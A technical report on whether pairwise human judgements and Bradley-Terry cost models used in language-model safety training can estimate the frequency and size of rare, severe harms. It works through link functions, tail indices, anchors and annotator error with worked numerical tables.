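# Can pairwise human comparisons reveal the tail of AI harm distributions?

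## Pairwise comparisons, cost models and harm distributions

A pairwise comparison is a judgement about which of two items has more of some quality. Developers of language models collect many of these judgements by paying workers, called annotators, to read two responses to the same request and record which is better or which is more harmful. The developers then use the judgements to fit a model that gives every response a score, and use the scores to train the language model away from harmful answers. This report asks whether such a score can represent harms that are very rare and very large.

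Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to poison a city's reservoir. One response swears at the user and refuses, while the other gives a workable plan that could kill thousands. The annotator marks the plan as worse, and the comparison records nothing else. If both responses had been refusals, one a little ruder than the other, the annotator would have made the same kind of mark.

Some datasets record more than which answer was preferred. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, collected 166,800 comparisons and also labelled 265,000 question-and-answer pairs by category of harm and by three grades of severity. Foul language is an example of minor harm, and polluting a major national water source is an example of severe harm, so the labels do separate minor harms from serious ones. But "severe" is the highest grade, so it includes both serious illness among the residents of one large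 city and a virus that causes a global pandemic.

### From comparisons to scores

The standard way to turn many such marks into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who used it for chess in 1928; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each item has a score. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

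P(A judged worse than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. A function that turns a score difference into a probability of choice is called a link function, and others are possible.

Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 1. The difference is 2 and the formula gives 0.88, so about 88 annotators in 100 should mark A as worse. Scores of 10 and 8 also give 0.88, because only the difference enters the formula. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 4 gives 0.98 and a difference of 7 gives 0.999. Expressed as odds, a difference of 2 is e², or about 7.4 to 1. The scores directly track how reliably people pick one response over the other, and inferring an amount of damage from them requires a further argument.

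Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded marks most probable. If annotators have compared A with B and B with C, the fit also places A relative to C, even though nobody compared them directly. An item that wins every comparison it enters has no finite best-fitting score, because raising its score always improves the fit a little (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). The reservoir plan may well be such an item, if "winning" means that annotators judge it worse. To get a finite score, a statistician has to add something to the data, usually a penalty on large scores.

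Scores for old responses are of little use when a chatbot keeps writing new ones, so developers replace the separate scores with one function that takes in text and outputs a score. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) replaced the last layer of a seven-billion-parameter language model with one that outputs a single number. They then trained the whole network until the differences between its outputs fitted the annotators' choices under the Bradley-Terry formula. The trained network can score any pair of prompt and response, including pairs that no annotator has read. It also puts responses to different prompts on a common scale. Separate scores could not do this, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt and so never compare the reservoir plan with an insult from another conversation. How well the common scale works depends on how the network generalises from one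 prompt to another.

Dai and colleagues trained two networks of this kind, because helpfulness and harmlessness pull apart. For a user who asks how to become a serial killer, a complete and well-organised answer ranks above a refusal on helpfulness and below it on harmlessness. Their annotators ranked each pair on both criteria separately. The helpfulness rankings went into a reward model, which gives a higher score to a preferred response, and the harmlessness rankings into a cost model, which gives a higher score to a more harmful one. (The cost model also used a safe-or-unsafe label on each response, which fixes where zero lies.)

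Neither kind of model needs absolute ratings of how good or harmful a response is. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the usual training objective only requires the model to rank pairs correctly. This is a large part of the objective's appeal, since annotators find it easier to compare responses than to score them. It is also why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

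### Three distributions that share the word "tail"

Harm here means the actual damage an AI output or action causes, measured in a unit such as money lost or people injured. A harm distribution gives the probability of each amount of harm. The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adopts for AI, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *CENTRY* (2026) reduces the two to one number, the expected magnitude of harm.

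Two risks can have the same expected severity but different chances of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who assigned probabilities to levels of severity for each of a list of AI risks, producing harm distributions based on opinion. Two of the risks had the same mean severity, 3.49 out of 5, but the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% for one and 16.6% for the other. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the difference may not be real, but comparing the means would miss it even if it were.

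When someone mentions the tail of a safety model, they could be referring to any of the following distributions.

A developer gets the score distribution by running a cost model over many outputs and plotting the scores in a histogram. Dai and colleagues published one for their test data. Its shape depends on the prompts in the test set as much as on the chatbot.

The severity distribution describes how large harms are when they occur, measured in dollars, injuries or deaths. High scores and high severities need not go together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI whose lead author works at an underwriting company, cites the case of Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar firm. The firm sued Google over fabricated claims in AI search results that, according to the report, cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. An annotator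 comparing that text with a bomb recipe would surely have marked the recipe as worse, even though most bomb recipes reach someone who does nothing with them.

The total-loss distribution covers everything that goes wrong in a period, such as a year. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, take the simplest version from insurance, the compound Poisson model:

total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N.

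N is the random number of harmful events in the period, and each Z is the severity of one event. Frequency is the average rate of events. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks frequency down into how often somebody starts a harmful sequence of events and how likely the sequence is to run to its end.

Multiplying frequency by mean severity gives the expected total, but very different situations can have the same total. Twenty incidents a year at $10,000 each and one incident every five years at $1 million both average $200,000 a year. In the second case, about four years in five have no losses, so someone who looked at a typical year would conclude that the system was harmless.

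This form of the model assumes that events are independent, which is doubtful for AI. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a single defect could hurt many customers at once. Total loss can then have a worse tail than the severity of any single claim would suggest.

### Quantiles, CVaR and the weight of a tail

The 1-in-100 quantile of severity is the level that one harm in a hundred exceeds. It does not depend on how far those harms exceed it, so if they all became ten times as severe, the quantile would stay the same. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at the 1-in-100 level is the average severity of the worst 1% of harms, so it would rise tenfold in that case.

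How quickly these figures grow at rarer levels depends on whether the tail is light or heavy. In an exponential tail, which is light, the chance of exceeding a given amount of harm shrinks by the same factor each time the amount rises by one unit. In a power-law tail, which is heavy, it shrinks by the same factor each time the amount doubles. The table compares an exponential and a power-law distribution, both with a mean harm of 1. The chance of exceeding x is exp(−x) for the exponential and 1/(4x²) for the power law, which has a minimum harm of 0.5.

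| Level | Exponential quantile | Exponential CVaR | Power-law quantile | Power-law CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 14.8 | 500 | 1,000 |

At the 1-in-100 level, the two distributions' quantiles differ by less than a tenth, so a developer who checked only that level would think the distributions were similar. At the one-in-a-million level, the quantiles differ by a factor of 36. Both distributions have the same expected harm, which *CENTRY* uses as its measure of risk.

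Statisticians summarise the shape of a tail with the tail index ξ. It is zero for an exponential, negative if harm has a hard maximum, and positive for a power law, where it equals one divided by the exponent (here 1/2). The generalized Pareto family of distributions covers all three cases.

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes heavy-tailed distributions as those in which rare extreme events dominate the aggregate, but this holds only if the tail is heavy enough. For a pure power law with ξ between 0 and 1, the worst fraction p of events accounts for a share p^(1−ξ) of all harm. In the table's example, the worst 1% of events account for 10% of the total, which is more than the exponential's 5.6% but far from dominant. With ξ at 0.9, the worst 1% account for 63%, and the worst one in 10,000 for 40%. Once ξ reaches 1, the mean is infinite,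 and the average of past harms does not converge as more are collected. An error of a few tenths in ξ can therefore change the conclusion about whether everyday incidents or a handful of disasters deserve most of the attention.

### Rare outputs at scale

All this matters more because people query language models billions of times a day, so even rare outputs can occur in large numbers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that if each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, a million queries a day produce one harmful output a day on average. At a billion queries a day, the average is a thousand.

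Ordinary testing can miss such outputs. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. When they took one response per request, choosing the most probable word at each step, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random responses per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response. Their automated judge only sorted responses into harmful and not harmful, so the study measured how often harmful responses occurred but not how severe they were.

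The evidence on severity is thinner. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though they warn that the data are noisy and cover a short period. Use grew so fast that the number of incidents still roughly doubled each year. Over a similar period, the worst individual cases became more severe, from a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented to lawsuits over wrongful deaths. Trout and colleagues conclude that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if little is done to control extreme risks. This is a forecast from a handful of cases, not a measured value of ξ. The pattern is still a problem for anyone who judges safety by the incident rate, because that rate can fall while the expected loss rises.

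A developer with a cost model and a large store of pairwise comparisons would like to use them to study the most severe harms, because comparisons are plentiful and records of catastrophic harm are scarce. Can answers to "which of these is worse?" reveal how often harms above some high level of severity occur, how they rank against one another, or how large they are? These questions need separate answers, because a cost model could rank every severe harm correctly and still be wrong about the frequency and size of all of them.

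## What comparisons can and cannot say about magnitude

If annotators always marked the more harmful of two responses as worse, their comparisons would reveal the order of the harms but not their size, however many comparisons a developer collected. Suppose three responses contain an insult, instructions for stealing a car and a plan to poison a reservoir. Whether their harms were 1, 2 and 3 in some unit or 1, 1,000 and 10 million, annotators would mark the plan as worse than the instructions and the instructions as worse than the insult.

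Error-free comparisons determine scores only up to an increasing transformation, which is a rule that changes numbers but keeps their order, such as squaring positive scores or taking exponentials. The transformed scores predict the same comparison results as the originals. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what various kinds of data can reveal about a reward function when the supply of data is unlimited. They conclude that error-free comparisons give only ordinal information, which is information about order. Amounts of harm are cardinal information, which also includes how far apart two items are.

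### Uses that need only a ranking

Some uses of a reward model never go beyond order. A developer can draw 16 responses to a prompt, score them all and send the user the best one, and no increasing transformation of the scores will change which one that is. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, call the property that matters here order consistency. If two responses have true scores r₁ and r₂ and learned scores q₁ and q₂, order consistency requires

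(q₁ − q₂)(r₁ − r₂) > 0

for every such pair. They note that this is enough for choosing among sampled responses, and for contextual bandits, which are problems where a system sees one situation, takes one action and receives one reward. The property is also fairly easy to learn. Sun and colleagues show that a model which agrees with reasonably accurate annotators on nearly all pairs must have most of the true order right, provided that annotators are right more often when the true gap is larger. The exact link function doesn't matter. A safety filter that blocks everything worse than a chosen example needs only the order, too.

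Knowing which answer is better on each prompt is not enough to rank two models when one is better on some prompts and worse on others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B gives slightly better answers on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. Counting wins would favor model B two to one, although model A is much better overall.

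Their Theorem 4.1 turns the example into an impossibility result. No algorithm given only which response is better can always pick the most preferred available model, however many comparisons it receives. The proof considers two developers who agree that model A is better on a medical prompt and model B is better on a style prompt. One cares more about medicine and prefers model A overall, while the other cares more about style and prefers model B. Their comparisons are identical, so the algorithm picks the same model for both developers, and one of them gets the model they like less.

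This doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues, who consider choices a system can make one prompt at a time. Training a language model is different, because each adjustment to the network affects many prompts. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples ended higher than it began. The training had traded performance on some prompts for performance on others, with no data on which prompts mattered more.

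*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system choosing between a risky action, which is usually good but occasionally catastrophic, and a safe one that is always mediocre. Ranking the three outcomes doesn't settle which action is better, because that depends on how much worse the catastrophe is. Weighing a rare disaster against frequent small harms requires the same information.

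### What choice frequencies measure

Real annotators disagree about which option is better. With enough annotators for each pair and a known link function, a developer can use the choice frequencies to recover every score difference, not just the order. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons can therefore reveal more than perfect ones.

This works only if the noise has the right form. If annotators made a mistake in 10% of comparisons regardless of how far apart the responses were, every frequency would be 90% or 10%, and the developer could recover only a ranking. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise also fail to give cardinal information, and that human choices rarely follow the assumed model exactly.

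Even when the noise has the right form, we still have to ask what a score difference measures. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give one derivation of the Bradley-Terry formula in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each response has a true value, and each annotator adds a personal bias to each value and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between an annotator's two biases has a logistic distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula follows.

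On this account, the unit of the score is the spread of the annotators' biases. If clearer guidelines halved that spread, all the score differences would double, even though the responses and the harm they cause would be unchanged. A score difference therefore measures how reliably people tell two responses apart, which need not match how much worse one of them is.

Whitfill and Slocum give an example of why the share of people who prefer a response doesn't show how much better it is. In one pair, the responses are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling error. In another, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone will choose correctly in both cases, so a Bradley-Terry model will assign about equal sizes to the two improvements.

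Differences in agreement are very hard to measure when nearly everyone agrees. Suppose a large panel found 99.9% agreement on the spelling error and 99.99% on the medical advice. Those figures correspond to score differences of 6.9 and 9.2. Sun and colleagues show that an error in the estimated probability p produces an error in the score difference roughly 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. That multiplier is about 9 when p is 0.88 and about 1,000 when p is 0.999. Even a panel large enough to overcome this would not measure how serious the harm is, since agreement on a spelling error depends on how easy the error is to spot.

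Most datasets are far from that point. Whitfill and Slocum note that they typically contain one comparison for each pair of responses, which can't reveal a frequency. A cost model therefore has to estimate frequencies by pooling pairs that the network treats as similar. Sun and colleagues contrast such sparse data with a public arena for ranking chatbots, which had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, or over 26,000 per model on average.

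Other signals of strength have the same weakness. Kaufmann and colleagues use the time annotators take to answer, assuming that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. In simulations, their method needed only 61% to 83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. But a fast answer is evidence that the decision was easy, and a decision can be easy for reasons other than severe harm, such as a spelling error.

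### Theorem 4.1 with known frequencies

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem assumes yes-or-no data without frequencies. Does it still hold if a developer knows both the frequencies and the link?

The proof of Theorem 4.1 fails if the probability of choosing a response depends on the difference in value through the same known link function on every prompt. Under the logistic formula, an improvement worth 0.2 units would then win 55% of comparisons, while one worth 100 would win almost all of them. The two developers in the proof would produce different frequencies, so an algorithm could tell them apart. A result in Whitfill and Slocum's own appendix shows that the algorithm needs only the value differences within each prompt, apart from one scale shared by all prompts. Their case against Bradley-Terry therefore rests on the spelling error and the lack of repeated comparisons as well as on Theorem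 4.1.

The impossibility also holds under a slightly different assumption. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) treat a language model as a set of m strategies for answering prompts, with a limited ability to match strategies to prompts. Training determines which strategies the model uses for which prompts. They prove that even with unlimited error-free comparisons, any training method will sometimes achieve an average value lower than the best achievable by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of m.

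They then allow for noise, with frequencies that follow

P(A preferred to B) = value of A / (value of A + value of B).

This is still a Bradley-Terry model, but the score is now the logarithm of the value. The shortfall can still be large, and in this case it grows at least in proportion to m. (The bound is higher than before because the values on one prompt can now be much larger overall than those on another, which the earlier result ruled out.)

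If every value in the formula for one prompt became a thousand times larger, the thousands would cancel and no frequency would change. If one answer about the reservoir is ten times as harmful as another, and one insult is ten times as harmful as another, annotators who respond to ratios will produce the same frequencies for both pairs. Nothing in the data will show that the reservoir answers are far more harmful than the insults.

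Comparisons across prompts would close this gap by linking the reservoir answers to the insults. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt. Without comparisons across prompts, only the network's generalisation links the two, which is a much weaker basis for a claim about catastrophes.

Zhao and colleagues suggest adding a few numerical labels, such as a flag on an especially bad response or a statement of how strong a preference is. They cite a voting theory result in which a number of labels proportional to (log m)² keeps the shortfall within a constant factor. The guarantee covers the trained model's average value, not the shape of a harm distribution, but it suggests that a small amount of cardinal data can help a lot.

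### How a transformation changes the tail

So far the missing information has concerned which model to prefer. It also determines whether the tail of harm is light or heavy.

Take the outputs that score above some threshold, and let S be the amount by which an output's score exceeds it. Suppose that S has an exponential distribution:

P(S > s) = exp(−s).

Now suppose that harm, measured in multiples of the harm at the threshold, is H = exp(kS), where k is a positive number. Call k the scale factor, since it converts score into harm. Harm exceeds h exactly when S exceeds ln(h)/k, so

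P(H > h) = exp(−ln(h)/k) = h^(−1/k).

This is a power law with exponent 1/k, so its tail index is ξ = k. An exponential tail in the scores has become a power-law tail in harm, and its heaviness depends entirely on k, which the comparisons don't measure.

One output in 10,000 above the threshold has an S greater than ln(10,000), or about 9.2. The corresponding harm is 10,000^k times the harm at the threshold, which is 100 times if k = 0.5 and 1,000,000 times if k = 1.5. The comparisons, the scores and their histogram are the same in both cases.

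Other increasing transformations give tails of every type. In the table, harm always equals 1 at the threshold and always rises with the score.

| Harm as a function of S | Type of tail | ξ | 1-in-10,000 harm | Mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 − exp(−S) | Ends at a maximum of 2 | −1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 + S | Exponential | 0 | 10.2 | 2 |
| exp(0.5 × S) | Power law | 0.5 | 100 | 2 |
| exp(S) | Power law | 1 | 10,000 | Infinite |
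| exp(1.5 × S) | Power law | 1.5 | 1,000,000 | Infinite |

Two of the rows have the same mean harm of 2, but their 1-in-10,000 harms differ by a factor of about ten. So fixing the average harm from outside data would not determine the shape of the tail.

The result ξ = k assumes that S follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. If the mean is β instead, ξ = kβ. If scores followed a standard normal distribution, harm would be lognormal, and its tail index would be zero for every k. With k = 1.5, the 1-in-10,000 harm would then be only about 265 times the harm at a score of zero. A developer therefore needs to know both k and how the scores are distributed in their tail.

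Engineers run into the same problem with quantities they can measure directly. In *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010) studied storm waves in the North Sea. Wave height is one natural measure, and its square is another, because the force of a wave on an offshore platform is proportional to its height squared. The estimated tail index was −0.12 for height, which implies that waves have a maximum possible height, but +0.11 for height squared, which implies that they have none. The 95% confidence intervals, −0.17 to −0.06 and 0.04 to 0.19, do not overlap.

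The choice of scale also affected the forecasts. Wadsworth and colleagues estimated a once-in-100-years wave height of 14.7 metres when they worked with height, and 16.3 metres when they worked with height squared and converted the answer back to metres. The two estimates move further apart for rarer events.

Squaring is a milder transformation than taking exponentials. Wadsworth and colleagues prove that raising a quantity to a power leaves its true tail index unchanged if the index is zero or negative, so the disagreement about the waves comes from fitting the theory to a limited range of data. If the tail is already a power law, squaring doubles the index. Taking exponentials can turn a light tail into a heavy one, as the table shows. Wave engineers can also measure the waves and are unsure only which of two known scales is better for extrapolation, whereas a developer with only comparisons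 doesn't know how the score relates to harm.

### Fixing k with two anchors

A good reply is that people's mistakes may follow a pattern that reveals the scale. According to Weber's law, which psychologists first found in judgements of weight and other physical quantities, the smallest difference people notice is a fixed proportion of the quantity they are judging. Someone who can barely tell 100 grams from 110 can barely tell 1,000 from 1,100.

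Apply this to harm. If annotators perceive the logarithm of harm plus some noise, and the noise has the same spread at every level of harm, then the probability of judging A worse than B depends only on the ratio of their harms. With logistic noise of scale k,

P(A judged worse than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ln H_A − ln H_B)/k)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score of ln(H)/k, up to an arbitrary constant. Solving for H gives harm proportional to exp(k × score), as in the derivation above. Here k is the noise in people's judgements, in units of log harm.

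The odds that an annotator judges A worse than B are (H_A/H_B)^(1/k), where k is larger when judgements are noisier. If A is twice as harmful as B, 80% of annotators will judge it worse when k = 0.5, 67% when k = 1 and 61% when k = 1.5. A given score difference therefore represents a larger ratio of harms when judgements are noisier.

Comparisons alone still don't reveal k, because the developer sees the score differences and not the ratios. Two anchors are enough to supply it. An anchor is an item whose harm is known or agreed from outside the comparisons, for instance from records of losses. The formula is

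k = ln(harm ratio) / score gap.

Suppose one anchor is known to be 100 times as harmful as the other, and their scores differ by 4.6. Since ln(100) is 4.6, k = 1. If the scores differed by 9.2 instead, k would be 0.5.

Comparisons can therefore help measure magnitude, despite the argument from transformations. If Weber's law holds, the link function is correct and the two anchors are good, comparisons determine the whole scale up to the higher anchor. The best argument for using comparisons to study severity is that they can do this with only two outside measurements.

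The estimate depends heavily on the quality of the anchors. If the lower anchor is at the threshold, the 1-in-10,000 score is 9.2 above it, twice as far as the higher anchor is. The extrapolated harm is therefore the threshold harm multiplied by the square of the anchors' harm ratio. With a ratio of 100, it is 10,000 times the threshold harm. If the true ratio could be anywhere from 33 to 300, the extrapolated harm could be anywhere from about 1,100 to 90,000 times the threshold harm.

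The score gap is uncertain too. A gap of 4.6 means that 99% of annotators mark the higher anchor as worse. If the true figure were 98%, or eight dissenters in a panel of 400, k would be 1.18 and the 1-in-10,000 harm would be about 54,000. If it were 99.5%, or two dissenters, k would be 0.87 and the harm about 3,000. Adding an item halfway between the anchors helps, because 91% agreement is easier to measure than 99%. With 400 judgements in total, split evenly between the two steps, the standard error of the gap falls from 0.50 to 0.35.

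More judgements can't remove the uncertainty about harms beyond the higher anchor. In this example, 1% of the outputs above the threshold score higher than that anchor. To estimate the size of their harms, the developer has to assume that k stays the same from there on. If k is 1 between the anchors, the 1-in-10,000 harm would be 1,000 times the threshold harm with k falling to 0.5 above the higher anchor, and 100,000 times with k rising to 1.5. Both possibilities fit the two anchors. The tail index is the value of k above the higher anchor, so the developer is assuming it rather than estimating it from the data.

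A constant k means that people can tell a disaster with 100,000 victims from one with 10,000 as reliably as they can tell 100 injuries from 10, and that the trained network's scores keep rising in step with those judgements. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends reading the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation, valid for the kind of responses that annotators have seen. The most extreme harms are the least like those responses. If people can no longer distinguish between very large harms, the scores will bunch together at the top. Each extra unit of score will then represent a larger multiple of harm than it did between the anchors, and a developer who extrapolates with the old k will underestimate the tail.

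Annotators could instead compare gambles, such as a certain small harm against a 1-in-100 chance of a large one, which avoids the need for Weber's law. Skalse and colleagues apply a result of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which implies that consistent preferences between gambles determine a scale of value, except for the choice of zero and unit. If the absence of harm counts as zero, someone who is indifferent between the two options above must regard the large harm as 100 times as bad as the small one. But this measures how bad people consider an outcome to be, which need not be proportional to the number of people injured, and it requires them to reason well about small probabilities.

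### What survives without k

If the developer has no anchors with known harms, or doesn't trust them, comparisons can still reveal some facts about the tail, because those facts are the same under every increasing transformation.

Pairwise comparisons can show how outputs rank by harm and how often outputs are worse than a named example. Suppose a particular car-theft guide scores 7, and one in 50,000 of a chatbot's outputs scores higher. The developer can then report that the chatbot produces something worse than that guide once in 50,000 responses. This holds whatever units the scores use, as long as the scores put outputs in the right order. The developer can also find an output that only 1 in 10,000 outputs exceeds in harm and show it to people, but can't measure how harmful it is from comparisons alone.

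Some comparisons between two chatbots also hold under any increasing transformation of the harm scale. Suppose chatbot A exceeds every level of harm less often than chatbot B does, which statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance. The transformation relabels the levels without changing how often each chatbot exceeds them, so the dominance remains. Chatbot A therefore has the lower mean harm and the lower CVaR on any such scale, provided these are finite, but how much lower depends on the scale.

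A ranking of responses by harm does not reveal each chatbot's mean harm, or even which mean is higher when neither chatbot dominates. Suppose each of two chatbots gives 10,000 responses. Chatbot A produces 1,000 minor harms and no severe ones, while chatbot B produces 100 minor harms and 10 severe ones. Chatbot B causes harm less often but severe harm more often, so neither dominates. Chatbot B does less harm on average if a severe harm is less than 90 times as bad as a minor one, and more if it is more than 90 times as bad. Even a ranking of all 20,000 responses would not show which is true, because it does not measure how much worse a severe harm is.

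Economists have long argued about the same problem in surveys of happiness, where people choose between answers such as "very happy" and "not too happy". Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, found that such answers can show that one group is happier than another on average only under conditions so strict that the data violated them in all nine research areas they examined. For example, whether men have become happier relative to women depends on whether happiness follows a normal or a lognormal distribution. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) describes later work by Kaiser and Vendrik, who traced such reversals to effects that differ between the lower and upper parts of the distribution. The two chatbots fit this pattern because chatbot B is better at the lower level of harm and worse at the higher one.

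CVaR is a little more robust than the mean when the aim is only to compare chatbots, although its value changes with k and can even become infinite. CVaR at the 1-in-1,000 level depends only on the worst 1 in 1,000 responses. Those are all minor harms for chatbot A and all severe harms for chatbot B, so B has the higher CVaR whether a severe harm is twice or a million times as bad as a minor one. More generally, if one chatbot has the worse output at every level rarer than the chosen level, it has the higher CVaR under every scale.

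It is hard to establish from data that two cumulative distributions don't cross. Bond and Lang observe that distributions estimated from large samples almost always cross somewhere, and any crossing allows some increasing transformation to reverse the order of the means. Researchers are most likely to miss a crossing at the most extreme levels, where each chatbot will have produced only a handful of outputs. Chatbot A produced no severe harms in 10,000 responses, but its true rate could still be 1 in 5,000.

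## How the choice of link function shapes the tail

Two anchors determine k only if the score gap between them is right, and that gap depends on the link function. If 99% of annotators mark one anchor as worse than the other, the gap is 4.6 under the logistic link of the Bradley-Terry model, 2.3 under a link that assumes normal noise, and 31.8 under one that assumes Cauchy noise.

### Where links come from

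In the 1920s the psychologist Louis Thurstone suggested that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone considers it. This adds random noise to each response's score, as the annotators' biases did in the derivation of the Bradley-Terry formula above. If A and B have scores a and b, then

P(A judged worse than B) = F(a − b),

where F(x) is the probability that the difference between the two noise terms is less than x. F is the link, so choosing a link means choosing a distribution for the noise.

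Normal noise gives the probit link, which Thurstone used. Gumbel noise, whose distribution is a lopsided bell curve, gives the logistic link, as Fang and colleagues explain. Cauchy noise has power-law tails, so it suits annotators whose impressions are usually close to the score but occasionally far off.

The table shows the gap each link implies for a given share of annotators who mark A as worse. The three scales have different units, so the brackets give each gap as a multiple of the same link's gap at 75%.

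| Share marking A as worse | Logistic | Normal | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 (0.37) | 0.25 (0.38) | 0.32 (0.32) |
| 75% | 1.1 (1) | 0.67 (1) | 1 (1) |
| 90% | 2.2 (2.0) | 1.3 (1.9) | 3.1 (3.1) |
| 99% | 4.6 (4.2) | 2.3 (3.4) | 31.8 (31.8) |
| 99.9% | 6.9 (6.3) | 3.1 (4.6) | 318 (318) |

Up to 90% agreement, the logistic and normal links give almost the same multiples, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice. Above 90%, the multiples diverge because disagreement falls at different rates as the score gap grows. Halving the number of dissenters takes roughly 0.7 more score under the logistic link, a smaller increase each time under the normal link, and a doubling of the gap under the Cauchy link. Comparisons between severe and mild harms belong in the bottom rows of the table.

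### One set of votes, three tails

Suppose harm is proportional to exp(k × score), one anchor is known to be twice as harmful as another, and 75% of annotators mark the more harmful anchor as worse. Each bracketed unit in the table then doubles the harm. A response that 99.9% of annotators judge worse than an item at the threshold is 78 times as harmful as that item under the logistic link and 24 times under the normal link. Under the Cauchy link, the multiple has 96 digits. A developer who believes in Cauchy noise therefore can't also believe that harm grows exponentially with score.

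The link also changes the tail index. Suppose large panels compare every output above the threshold with the threshold item. For one output in 100, the odds that an annotator marks it as worse are at least 100 to 1; for one in 10,000, they are at least 10,000 to 1, and so on. A logistic score is the logarithm of these odds, so the scores have an exponential tail and harm has a power-law tail with ξ = k, which is 0.63 here. The normal link turns the same votes into scores with a normal tail, so harm is roughly lognormal and ξ is zero. Under the Cauchy link, the scores follow a power law, and taking exponentials gives harm a tail heavier than any power law.

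| Level | Harm, logistic link | Harm, normal link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18 | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 334 | 46 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6,100 | 132 |

Harm is measured in multiples of the threshold harm. At the one-in-a-million level, the two estimates differ by a factor of 46, even though they come from the same votes.

Ordinary training won't correct a bad choice of link. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that a Bradley-Terry fit to data that violate the model converges to the closest Bradley-Terry approximation, weighting each pair by how often it appears. If one comparison in a thousand is between a severe harm and a mild one, the fit will mostly depend on the other 999. On the paper's measure of closeness, predicting 99% agreement when the true rate is 99.9% counts as about the same error per comparison as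 predicting 70% when the true rate is 75%, although the first error is about nine times as large in units of score.

### Reversed answers

Suppose annotators give the opposite of their real judgement in 1% of comparisons, because they misread a response or click the wrong button. Even the reservoir plan would then be judged worse than a mild insult in at most 99% of comparisons. A logistic fit that ignores these errors therefore caps the gap between any two directly compared items near 4.6. In the example above, every output more than about 18 times as harmful as the threshold item would look equally bad, and the tail would seem to have an upper limit.

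The remedy is to put the error rate into the model. If ε is the probability of a reversal and p is the probability of a judgement without errors,

observed win rate = ε + (1 − 2ε) × p.

For an observed win rate w and a logistic link, this gives

gap = ln[(w − ε) / (1 − w − ε)].

If a pair has a win rate of 98.5% and there are no errors, the gap is 4.2. An error rate of 1% raises it to 5.3, and 1.4% raises it to 6.9. At 1.5% the gap is infinite, because errors then account for all the dissent.

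*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, on the grounds that human error doesn't vanish when one option is far better. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so this amounts to a 5% reversal rate. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that the 2017 paper did not say where the 10% came from, and fits the rate to data instead.

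Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, also estimated the reversal rate, putting it at about 5% of 3,504 votes by experts comparing the electronic structures of crystals. They fitted the scores on four-fifths of the comparisons, then used the rest to estimate the reversal rate and the factor that converts score gaps into log-odds. Using separate comparisons matters because a flexible network can fit its training votes almost perfectly, mistakes included, which makes the reversal rate look too low.

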